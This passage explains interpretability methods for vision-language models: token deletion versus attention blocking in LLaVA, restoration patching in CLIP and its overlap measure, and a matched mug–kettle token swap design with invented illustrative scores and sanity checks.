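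Blocking attention to an object's tokens can hurt performance less than replacing them. On questions such as "What is on the bed?", Neo and colleagues found that replacing the object's tokens and the ring of tokens around them made 87% of LLaVA's correct answers wrong. When they left those tokens in place but stopped the final token from attending to them in any layer, performance fell only to 67% of its original level. Information about the object could still reach the final token through other image tokens or the words of the question, so the smaller effect is not evidence that the object's tokens are less important than the replacement test suggests.

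In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report results that seem to contradict the deletion studies. They added noise to an image, restored one token at a time from the clean run and measured how much of CLIP's image–text similarity returned. Across 100 samples, the correlation between the effect of restoring a token and the token's overlap with the target object was only 0.06. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 in five larger models and was near zero in a sixth.

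The paper's measure of overlap, intersection over union, explains some of this. A patch that lies entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores 0.05. The paper gives an influential token with an overlap of 0.049 as an example of a poor match, but that token could lie fully inside the object's box. The measure also depends on object size, which weakens a correlation across images. The share of each patch that lies inside the object would be a better measure. Even then, the results could differ from those of deletion, because restoring a token tests whether it is sufficient to recover the output, while deleting it tests whether it is necessary.

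The results of all these methods depend on the layer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) found that patching spatial directions in ten vision-language models affected the answer only at middle to deep layers. If an intervention has no effect at one layer, that is weak evidence about its effect at others.

### A matched swap for the mug

The mug and kettle pairs for measuring spread, which are identical outside the area the two objects cover, also work for patching. A researcher can take the tokens in that area from either image and all other tokens from either image, then measure the model's preference for "mug" over "kettle" in each of the four combinations. With invented scores, positive for "mug", one layer might give:

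| Object's tokens | All other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | Mug | +4 |
| Mug | Kettle | +2 |
| Kettle | Mug | −2 |
| Kettle | Kettle | −4 |

Changing the object's tokens changes the score by 6 points, whichever image supplies the rest. Changing the other tokens changes it by 2 points. Position and background pixels are the same in both images, so they cannot explain either effect, and the 2 points must come from information that attention has spread from the object. If the two effects were not additive, each group's influence would depend on the other, and the researcher would have to report all four scores.

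The other tokens should have no effect before the first attention step, which provides a check on the code. The class token needs a separate swap, because in late layers it may account for most of the effect of the "other" group. A sham swap between two photographs of the same mug in the same place, with slightly different lighting, shows how much the score changes when the class stays the same.
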